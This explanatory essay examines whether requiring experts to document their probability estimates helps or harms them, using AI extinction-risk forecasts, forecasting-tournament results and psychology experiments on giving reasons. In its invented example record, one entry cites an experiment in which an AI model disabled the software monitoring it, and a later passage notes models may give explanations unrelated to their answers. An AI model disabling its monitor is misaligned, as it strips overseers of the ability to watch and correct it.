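# The costs of requiring experts to document their judgments

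## What does a documentation requirement ask of an expert?

Expert judgment is an estimate that rests partly on a specialist's assessment because data or models alone do not settle the question. A car insurer mostly doesn't need it, since past accidents among similar drivers give a usable figure. A government estimating how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster has no comparable record, so it asks people who know the field, who answer partly from data and partly from experience.

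Many of the bodies that collect experts' estimates also want the reasoning in writing. An evidence record is a written account of the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind an estimate, kept so that others can trace how it was reached. A documentation requirement forbids anyone to issue or use an estimate without an evidence record of a specified kind. The obvious drawback is the time it takes the expert. Critics allege less obvious drawbacks, including that the requirement can make the estimate itself worse, which would matter most when there is nothing else to go on.

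Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is one such case. People who discuss it often quote a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker.

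People who give the same probability may mean different things by it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, and in the same interview said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The median answer was also 10% when AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes that question as covering extinction and any similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel called LEAP, gives forecasts of a catastrophe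 in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years, some time before the end of 2100. The median expert put the chance at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe that killed a fifth of humanity in 2070 and left the rest to rebuild would fit LEAP's definition, but not Hinton's and probably not AI Impacts'.

### A record for "10% by 2100"

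If an expert publishes the estimate "10% by 2100", her full record might look like the table below. Everything in this example is invented except the survey medians.

| Entry | What she writes | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Event and horizon | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within five years, before the end of 2100 | |
| Date | 1 October 2026 | |
| Starting point | Forecasting Research Institute medians: 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow; she gives each case an even chance | 6% |
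| Laboratory test | A published experiment in which a model disabled the software that monitored it | 9% |
| Government action | The same survey's median: a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds by 2030 | 8% |
| Private knowledge | Talks with engineers, and a feel for how models misbehave after fifteen years of training them | 10% |
| Assumptions | Progress is either rapid or slow; the laboratory result carries over to ordinary use | |
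| What would change it | About 7% if nobody can repeat the experiment; 15% if the same behaviour turns up in ordinary use | |

A reader can use the expert's record without accepting her outlook. Her starting point is a weighted average, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. A reader who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, rather than her 50%, can redo the sum and start from 3.6%.

The effect of the laboratory test takes more care to record. The test raised her probability from 6% to 9%, so her odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) rose from 0.064 to 0.099, a factor of about 1.55. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, this factor is how many times more likely she thinks the test result is in a world heading for the catastrophe than in one that is not. A reader who starts at 1% and trusts her reading of the test should multiply his own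 odds by 1.55, which gives about 1.5%. If he added her three percentage points instead, he would get 4%, which is too high. A careful record would therefore state the factor, although few experts could defend 1.55 against 1.3 or 2.

### What institutions ask for, and why

Institutions usually ask for less than this table, or for something in a different form. The loosest requirement is a free-text rationale, a few sentences in the expert's own words. LEAP's forecasters wrote them, and so did participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which specialists typically answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. One participant in the Delphi study wrote that mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe but that severe misalignment of values remains probable, because models are complex and develop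 fast. A reader can tell which way the expert leans, but the expert cited no source and did not explain how far any consideration moved the estimate or what would change their mind.

Other institutions use a fixed checklist of standards, such as the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence products must meet. A reviewer decides whether the document complies with each item. The sample record would do well on describing its sources and separating evidence from assumptions, but badly on alternative explanations, because the expert never considers whether the model disabled its monitor through an ordinary software fault.

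Under a scoring requirement, the reviewer grades the quality of the evidence instead of ticking a box. A pedigree score, for example, rates how someone produced the information behind a number. On a scale from 0 to 4, the published experiment might earn a 3 and the talks with engineers a 1.

A legally required report is more binding than any of these, because the law specifies what it must contain and leaving something out has consequences. US federal courts can exclude a hired expert witness's testimony if the side calling the witness has not handed over a signed report of the witness's opinions and the basis for them.

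People require documentation for different reasons. They may hope to improve the judgment itself, on the theory that an expert who has to explain her reasons will notice a bad one. They may want others to be able to check the judgment, or want to pass on the expert's knowledge to her successor. They may also want to assign blame when an estimate goes wrong.

A record can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the expert settled on 10% in August and filled in the table in October, the table did not improve her judgment, though a reader can still check most of it. Her successor would learn that the talks with engineers mattered, but not what the engineers told her. The table's date and list of sources would satisfy an inquiry into blame, which would have little use for the column of running estimates. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by the psychologists Tetlock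 and Mellers (2011), makes the related point that having to answer to someone for a judgment may change how analysts think, or only what they say they think.

### The case for traceable estimates

If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask to see their evidence. The example comes from AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and one can accept its point without accepting the essay's conclusion that probability estimates of existential risk from AI have no place in policy. A number alone is no reason to believe a forecast, and an expert's reputation is a weak substitute for reasons when nobody has a track record on the question.

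Records also let readers notice when two experts are relying on the same evidence. Suppose a second expert also starts at 6% and moves to 9% because of the laboratory test. A reader who treats their judgments as independent will multiply the odds by 1.55 twice and arrive at about 13%. The right answer is still 9% because there was only one test, but the reader can see this only if both experts recorded why they changed their estimates.

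Something similar happens on a large scale with language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The models' closer agreement would be strong evidence if they had judged independently. Kauk also asked for a brief explanation with each answer, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. He concludes that the models are probably not judging independently, and that their figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written. The explanations do not prove this, since most cited no such source and a model may give a reason that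 played no part in its answer, but they offer a clue that the numbers alone could not.

Documentation also makes omissions easier to see. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the total probability into four components and notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet elicited expert estimates of them. Someone who gives only a total may have thought hard about one component and barely at all about another. In LEAP's written rationales, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted it. A reader who knows of that disagreement can check whether another expert's record addresses it and, if not, ask the expert.

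The median answer to the AI Impacts question also changed over time, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. Researchers may have learned something in between, or they may just have become more pessimistic. Different people may also have replied, since Portfolio reports that only about one in ten of those invited in the later round did so. A reader can't tell from the medians which explanation is right. With two dated records from one expert, a reader can much more easily see whether the new number comes with new evidence or with a gloomier reading of the same evidence.

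### All the evidence, or all that fits on the page

Much of this appeal to evidence goes back to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, among others, introduced into the theory of probability. According to this principle, a probability should rest on all the relevant evidence one has. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, illustrates it with the weather. In a sunny region the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, but if the barometer has fallen, it is 95%. A forecaster who has seen the fallen barometer and sticks to 20% because she likes sunshine is making a mistake.

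Schurz also presents the statistician I. J. Good's proof that taking free evidence into account can never lower the expected value of one's decisions. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 3 to a hiker if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. At a 20% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so she leaves it behind. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the expected value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so she takes it. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance is 15% and she leaves the umbrella at home. For these chances to average 20%, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen, so checking it is worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or 0.175 per trip. If the time and effort of checking outweigh that gain, she does better to ignore the barometer. Good's result assumes that evidence takes almost no time or effort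 to acquire, which is not true for an expert who must document every item she relies on.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, pointed out that people routinely estimate probabilities without listing their evidence. Someone asked for the chance that a personal acquaintance will live another fifteen years may find it impossible to set out everything he knows about the man. Suppes took this as a reason to doubt that probabilistic reasoning needs an explicit list of the total evidence. The example poses a problem for documentation requirements even if one keeps the principle of total evidence. That principle concerns the evidence an expert uses, and her written record may leave some of it out.

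### Judging the reasoning or the result

How an expert responds to a documentation requirement depends partly on what she expects her superiors to judge. They may judge how she reached the estimate (process accountability), whether it proved accurate (outcome accountability), or a mix of the two. Tetlock and Mellers find real arguments for both kinds. Those who favour judging the process say it is unfair to punish analysts for events outside their control, and that analysts who fear such punishment will stay close to the consensus or raise their scores by answering easy questions. Those who favour judging outcomes reply that process rules turn into ritual, and that analysts waste effort on convincing superiors of their rigour.

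When an expert estimates "10% by 2100", others have to judge her almost entirely on her process rather than on the outcome, and in practice they judge the record of that process. Nobody can give the estimate a final score before the century ends, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 10% was a good number. She therefore has every reason to care how the record looks.

Critics allege that documentation requirements cause four problems. Experts may practice defensive documentation, recording what will protect them from blame whether or not it informs the reader. They may tick boxes, meeting the letter of a requirement without doing the thinking behind it. A form with a space for a number may lead them into false precision, stating a figure or score more precisely than the evidence supports, as with the factor of 1.55. And the rule may exclude unarticulated evidence,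 the experience or pattern recognition that moves an expert's estimate but that she cannot state as reasons. The expert in the example would publish 8% if she could count only what she can write down and source.

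## Does having to give reasons make a judgment more accurate?

Across many psychology experiments, having to give reasons improved some judgments, made no difference to others and made a few worse. The effect depends a good deal on the task and on what people think their audience will judge.

### Forecasters graded on their reasoning

The experiment closest to an expert's real work ran for ten months in 2014 and 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. For each question they answered, they entered a probability, which they could justify in writing and revise until the question closed.

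The researchers gave all these participants the same 90-minute training, which included how to look up how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly split the participants into three groups. They told one group that only the accuracy of its forecasts would count, another that only the quality of its process would count, and the last that both would count equally.

A forecaster's process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from counts of the forecasts she made per question, the hyperlinks she put in each justification, the news links she clicked on and the analytical comments she wrote. The researchers chose these counts because forecasters who scored high on them had been more accurate in the tournament's first three years. The other half came from forecasters who were not competing with her. They read her justifications without seeing her probability and rated them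 from one to five for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each justification.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a probability forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the missile test a 20% chance and no test takes place. She was off by 0.2 on "yes" and by 0.2 on "no", so she scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If North Korea had tested a missile, she would have scored 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

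The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. They also counted how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a justification.

| What counted | Feedback during the season | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings after which the reader changed her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Process scores every month | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy equally | Both kinds of score | 0.30 | 9.9% |
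| Accuracy | Accuracy scores as questions closed | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The process group did worst. The margin was not large, but it is hard to attribute to chance. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63% probability would score about 0.28, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.33.

The difference between individual forecasters was even smaller, with a typical member of the process group scoring 0.018 worse than a typical member of the accuracy group. When the researchers measured plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance, they could not detect a difference between the two groups. Individuals in both groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones.

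Averaging may explain why the gap was wider between groups than between people. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 60% and another gave it 80%. They score 0.32 and 0.08, or 0.20 on average, but their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Two forecasters who had both said 70% would have gained nothing from averaging. If grading people on process makes them think more alike, averaging their forecasts helps less. The two gaps come from different calculations, so comparing them only weakly supports this explanation, though the researchers did expect process accountability to push people towards standard practice.

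### Why the process group fell behind

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training's guidelines were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps using the guidelines and having high activity counts were signs of a good forecaster more than causes of good forecasts. Someone who follows the news closely will tend to cite more articles, but adding links to please a grader doesn't teach a forecaster more about North Korea. Deliberate padding is probably not the main explanation for the process group's result, since the researchers described the scoring only in general terms and never told participants which counts went into it.

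Feedback is another possible cause. The accuracy group got a new score whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group learned how their questions turned out but did not see a full breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being graded on reasoning from the effect of going months without an accuracy score. A gap that widens over the season would be consistent with the accuracy group learning from its scores.

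All three groups could write justifications, so the experiment shows what happened when graders marked people on their reasons, but it did not test whether writing reasons down is better than writing none. Institutions that require an evidence record usually have someone check it, so the result is still relevant to documentation requirements, though more to the checking than to the writing.

The researchers also studied people whom they did not hold accountable for anything and who got no feedback. These people produced an average forecast that scored 0.41, far worse than the accuracy group's 0.28. Accountability may explain the gap, but the two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers had recruited these people separately, through press coverage of the tournament, and had not assigned them at random. These people also had no training, but this probably mattered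 little, because an untrained group that was accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

The process group's justifications helped readers more because they changed readers' forecasts more often. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the justification, and the average improvement per change was also about the same. Out of 1,000 readings, justifications from the process group would have led to about 106 changes, about 90 of them improvements, compared with 82 changes and 70 improvements for the accuracy group. The process group's extra effort went into explaining, which benefited readers but did not improve the writers' own forecasts. These readers had the same training as the writers and were making forecasts of their own, so a minister or a journalist might benefit less from the same text.

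### Where explaining helps

Explaining an answer is most likely to help when writing out the reasoning exposes the mistake. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is ten cents. But writing out the sum shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents.

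An online experiment with 3,667 participants compared ways of making people think harder, using five reasoning problems of this type. About 200 participants had to explain each answer in at least a sentence. People who solved the problems without explaining got an average of 2.24 right, and those who explained did slightly better, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A short course on common reasoning errors worked much better. To make experts reason more carefully, teaching them may do more than asking them for an explanation.

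Written justification can also improve judgments about people. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students play a manager and rate four employees they watched on video in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers had fixed the proportion of good and bad scenes in advance, so they knew how well each employee had done. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the employees more accurately. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report a similar finding from a 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim, in which people predicted how others had filled in a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and more realistic about how often they would be right.

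The effect also depends on which reasons people write down. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to choose between two answers, write down a reason, and then state the probability that they had chosen correctly. People who wrote a reason against their own answer stated more realistic probabilities, but writing a reason in favour of it did not help. Because the participants had already chosen, the exercise could improve only the stated probability. That is still relevant to risk estimates, where the probability is the judgment experts are asked to make.

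In 1991 the psychologist Koehler suggested why giving supporting reasons might even make a judgment less accurate. Someone who explains why an event would happen has to assume for the moment that it will, and then interprets the rest of the evidence on that assumption, so the event seems more likely than before. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) cites a study by Wilson and LaFleur that found the same danger in people's predictions about themselves. After analysing their reasons for acting in a certain way, people became more confident that they would act as they had predicted, but their predictions became less accurate. These experiments therefore give more support to a form that asks an expert for the best evidence against her estimate than to one with a blank box marked "rationale", which she can fill entirely with arguments for it.

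### Experiments that found no effect

The most direct test of a traceable record found no effect on accuracy. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) showed 144 people pictures of bugs and asked them to estimate how poisonous each one was, from 0 to 50. The clues were the length of the bug's legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. In training, participants made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each one. On 20 of these, without warning, people in one group had to explain their estimates so that another person could reproduce them. The closer that person came, the better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

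Participants then judged 15 new bugs without any help. Those who had written explanations were off by 6.2 points on a typical bug, compared with 5.5 for those who had not. Individuals varied so much that this small difference means little. The researchers calculated that results like these were more than five times as likely if explaining had no effect as if it had one.

In this first experiment the clues interacted, so that the effect of long legs, for example, depended on the wings. Hoffmann and colleagues expected people to do best on such a task by remembering similar bugs, and thought explaining would get in the way. In a second experiment, with 110 people, they made the clues add up, with four points for each step on one clue, three for each step on another, and so on. They expected explaining to help here by encouraging people to work out the weights. Explaining did not hurt in the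 first experiment or help in the second.

Right after writing an explanation, people were slightly less confident in their estimate. That could be useful in a field where many experts are overconfident, but the effect was small and had disappeared by the next bug. Hoffmann and colleagues also rated how much information each explanation contained. People who wrote fuller explanations were hardly more accurate than people who wrote thin ones (the correlations were −0.03 and 0.16), so a reviewer who graded the explanations would have learned almost nothing about whose estimates to trust.

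These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in three studies that people judged better when they were accountable for their process than when they were accountable for their results, as long as the effects of the clues simply added up. The advantage disappeared when the clues interacted. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most such studies compare process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas they compared process accountability with no accountability. The process groups in the earlier studies may have looked good because the pressure to get results had made the outcome groups worse.

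This would also help explain why outcome accountability did worse in the laboratory but better in the tournament. Telling people in a single session that only results count puts them under pressure without showing them how to improve. Tournament participants had ten months and more than a hundred questions to find out what works.

Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, also found no effect. They showed 153 students fifteen facts about each of four apartments, one at a time for four seconds each. Some students then spent four minutes listing what they liked and disliked about each apartment, while others only thought about the choice, worked on a distracting task or answered at once. All the groups told the best apartment from the worst about equally well. Nobody was going to read the lists, so the study tested the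 effect of giving reasons without accountability.

The same researchers did find a benefit from a different kind of record. In their second experiment, students chose among four cars after seeing 48 facts. Of those who could take notes while the facts appeared, 71% picked the car with the most good features, against 49% of those who had to think from memory. This evidence is weak, because the difference was barely statistically significant and note-taking did not do significantly better than the other two conditions. But it fits the idea that writing helps when there is too much to remember. If so, an expert would gain more from logging evidence as it arrives than from writing a justification afterwards.

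### Where explaining does harm

Tetlock and Boettger showed how having to justify a judgment can make it less accurate. They asked 160 Berkeley students to predict the grades of a fictional student named Robert, and told them to answer 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had no useful information. Some students learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts that an earlier group of students had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Half of all the students expected to discuss their judgments afterwards in a recorded interview.

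When students knew only how many hours Robert studied, their predictions averaged about 0.6 grade points away from 3.0, whether or not they expected an interview. Adding useless facts moved both groups' predictions closer to 3.0, as psychologists already knew it would, but the shift was larger among students who expected an interview. Their predictions averaged 0.11 points from 3.0, compared with 0.32 for students who expected no interview. For a Robert who studied 31 hours a week, that is roughly the difference between predicting 3.1 and predicting 3.3.

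Accountability made the students who expected an interview work harder and use more of the information they had, but it did not make them better at telling which of it mattered. In notes on their thoughts, one took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and would therefore get poor grades, and another reasoned that playing sports meant he had energy and would get good ones. These students also made more use of the additional facts when they were relevant. When told that Robert also enjoyed his courses, their predictions moved 0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67 for the other students.

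Robert had no real grades, so the experiment could measure how much people relied on useless facts but could not directly measure accuracy. The researchers had also said the interview would be about the types of information people use to form impressions, which may have encouraged students to use more of it. But Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found a similar result in 1996. Hoffmann and colleagues report that people in the 1996 experiments who had to account for how they reached their judgments used irrelevant information more often. Overall, they were no more accurate. Their probabilities matched the actual frequencies better in one experiment, and they were better at giving high probabilities to the right cases in another, but neither gain appeared in both.

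A documentation requirement can make judgments less accurate if reviewers favor long lists of evidence. An expert then has a reason to find meaning in every item, and each weak item can pull her estimate away from the few that deserve weight.

Explaining can also harm judgments that people normally make by feel. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe two 1991 studies by Wilson and Schooler. In one, people who analysed why they liked or disliked various jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who just tasted them. In the other, students who thought hard about their choice of college courses were less likely to sign up for the ones that earlier students had rated highly. Disagreeing with experts about jam may not be an error, but predictions about basketball games can be checked against the results. Halberstadt and Levine found in 1999 that people who thought about their reasons predicted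 college games less accurately than people who relied on intuition.

This study should worry forecasters most, and it would be useful to know how well it holds up. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, cite another study of reasons and sports predictions, an unpublished 1996 manuscript by Reifman and colleagues. In related research, Thorsteinson and Withrow note that most published experiments find that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, while unpublished experiments give this less support. Findings that thinking spoils judgment are surprising, and surprising findings are easier to publish, so the published record may make explaining look more harmful than it is.

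Sieck and colleagues found that writing down reasons made judgments worse in a task that is closer to what analysts do. Students rated how well pairs of stories matched, and those who wrote down reasons first were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. In one story, a hawk gives some of her feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and he promises to leave hawks alone. A good match would be a story about a small country that survives a badly aimed missile attack, then sells computers to the attacker and gets a promise of peace. A poor match would have another bird and another hunter but a different plot, in which the hunter breaks his word. Birds and hunters are easy to put into words, and the researchers argue that people give more weight to what they have just described.

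McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found both effects in one laboratory study. Explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on a task the researchers classed as intuitive and better on one they classed as analytic. This distinction is the most useful way to sort the experiments, but it is imperfect, since Hoffmann and colleagues tried a task of each type and found no effect on either. A risk estimate tends to involve both kinds of work. The expert who published "10% by 2100" started by averaging two survey medians, which she will do better if she has to show her work. She then adjusted the result for how models "feel" after fifteen years of training them. For that step, she might do better to note the size of the adjustment than to invent an argument for it.

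### What the audience wants, and whether it can keep score

Accountability also works differently when people know what their audience hopes to hear. Mero and Motowidlo told some students that their employees' earlier ratings had been too low, and the students who had to justify their ratings then gave higher ones than the students who did not. In a thesis entitled *The social context of accountability*, 191 participants rated an interviewer's performance. Those who were accountable and had heard that a supervisor thought poorly of the interviewer gave lower ratings, which were further from the correct overall level. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers who judge advertisements, argues that having to justify a decision can also change how people reach it, by pushing them towards the style of reasoning their own department favours, whether that relies on numbers or personal taste.

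The most promising arrangement in these experiments is to judge people on process and outcome together. In the tournament, individuals judged on both were as accurate as those in the accuracy group, as far as the researchers could tell, and their justifications changed readers' minds almost as often as those of the process group. Their group's average forecast was slightly less accurate than the accuracy group's (0.30 against 0.28, where lower is better), but that loss seems worth accepting for reasoning that others can use. The researchers tried only an equal weighting, and a different one might do better or worse. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, most existing systems already mix the two.

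However, somebody has to be able to score the outcomes. In the laboratory studies with a measurable right answer, that answer was available at once or within weeks, and the people who judged bugs saw it after every attempt in training. In the tournament, it arrived within months. The tournament's researchers thought their findings were most relevant to forecasts one or two years ahead, and left open whether they would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

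An expert who estimates "10% by 2100" gets no such chance. An institution could score her on related questions that close within a year or two, and judge her written reasoning on the long-range ones. The scores would at least show whether she forecasts well in her field. Relying on them for long-range questions assumes that skill at short-range questions carries over, which none of these experiments tested. Without such scores, she is in the same position as the tournament's process group but has less to learn from, because the group's members found out how their questions turned out.

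## What happens to judgments that resist being put into words?

The expert who published "10% by 2100" had one entry in her record that no reviewer could check, the feel for misbehaving models that she had developed over fifteen years of training them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell, and he called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same. How much is lost when a documentation requirement leaves out tacit knowledge depends on how good the expert's hunches are.

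### Nurses who knew before the blood test

Some judgments are valuable even though the expert cannot at first explain them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses who cared for newborn babies in intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but they could not at first tell researchers how they knew. The researchers then questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they had been responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to build a training programme.

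A form with a box for "evidence of infection" would probably have missed what the nurses knew. A conscientious nurse might have left it blank or filled it with textbook signs, some of which might have been misleading. But the nurses could describe what they knew once somebody asked about particular babies. A judgment may therefore be unarticulated only because nobody has done the interviewing yet, and an institution that wants to learn what its experts know may get more from a skilled interviewer than from a stricter form. Interviews take far longer, though, and few risk analysts have anything like the blood tests that showed these researchers whether the nurses were right.

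### Reasons that did no work

People who don't know why they reached a judgment can usually still give a reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgments. A person may fail to notice what influenced her, or notice it without realising that it had any effect. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. A reader of their explanations would have learned what people look for in stockings, but not why these shoppers chose as they did.

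Psychologists disagree about how well people can report their own thinking. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson as one side of a debate with Ericsson and Simon, who defended some kinds of verbal report. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in what people say while they work on a problem than in explanations they give later. An expert who settles on a number in August and writes down her reasons in October is giving the kind of report they trust less.

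### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein looked for where they disagreed about intuition and found that they mostly agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails and Klein had spent much of his admiring experts whose intuition works. Both thought that an intuitive judgment deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback.

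Chess meets both conditions, since its rules never change and every game ends in a result. Strong players need about ten years to learn the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that let them spot a good move at once. Fires are less predictable, but commanders can learn how they spread and soon find out whether they judged a fire correctly. Klein found that experienced commanders usually considered only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if it seemed to work.

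An expert's confidence in a judgment does not make it reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

A forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe fails both tests. Nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes and near misses from which to learn what precedes them, and feedback on the forecast would come too late to use. An expert's gut feeling about the overall probability therefore deserves no special trust, however long she has worked in the field.

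An engineer who trains AI models often guesses how one will behave and sees the answer within days, so her hunch that a certain safeguard will fail may be reliable, at least while new models behave much like the ones she learned on. That hunch is a weaker guide to whether a tenth of humanity will die, because the outcome also depends on governments, militaries and luck, and she has had no practice at predicting how they would combine. A useful record would therefore present her hunch as a judgment about the safeguard, the kind of question she has practised on.

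### What leaving it out does to the number

Suppose two experts both start from a 5% chance of catastrophe and cite the same published evidence, which they judge to double the odds. Each also has a hunch she cannot explain. The first expert's hunch triples her odds, and the second's cuts hers to a third. Statisticians call these factors of 2, 3 and 1/3 likelihood ratios.

| | First expert | Second expert |
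|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 5% |
| After the stated evidence (ratio 2) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Ratio for the unarticulated evidence | 3 | 1/3 |
| Full estimate | 24% | 3.4% |

As before, the calculation uses odds, and 5% is odds of 0.053. Doubling that gives 0.105, or 9.5%. Multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.316, or 24%, while dividing it by 3 gives 0.035, or 3.4%. The multiplication assumes that the hunch adds something to the stated evidence. If the first expert's unease comes partly from the experiment she has already cited, she has counted that experiment twice and 24% is too high.

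If a rule makes both experts publish only what they can document, both publish 9.5%. This cuts one expert's estimate by more than half and nearly triples the other's, so leaving out hunches can make an estimate either more or less alarming. The rule also hides that the experts' real estimates differ by a factor of seven. Readers see two specialists who agree exactly, and may well be reassured. Knowing about the rule doesn't help them much, because they can't tell whether to adjust the published figure up or down.

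The first expert could instead publish 24% and say that the evidence she has documented supports only 9.5%. A reader who started at 1% would end up at 2% if he accepted the cited evidence and ignored her hunch, at 5.7% if he also trusted the hunch completely, and somewhere in between if he trusted it partly. He may misjudge the hunch, but he knows that he is deciding how much to trust it. A strict documentation requirement forbids her to publish this version.

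Her remaining option is to invent reasons until the record adds up to 24%. She need not be lying, since Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that she may believe all of them. The reader then moves to 5.7% without knowing that part of her case is a hunch. If her added reasons rest on public facts he had already taken into account, he counts those facts twice. If somebody later refutes her added reasons, he will drop the ratio of 3, even though whatever actually moved her is no less reliable than before. This outcome is the worst of the three for the reader, but a reviewer who checks for gaps will prefer it to the other two.

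### The sea-level range of 2007

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, faced a choice of this kind in its 2007 report. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had been speeding up. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, off the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the sea. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce such events.

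The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) gave a range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios. Together the ranges ran from 0.18 to 0.59 metres, for the 2090s compared with the end of the twentieth century. The IPCC labelled them "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The models lacked the full effects of such changes "because a basis in published literature is lacking", so the IPCC instead assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003. If the flow grew in step with temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The IPCC could not rule out a larger rise, and said it understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

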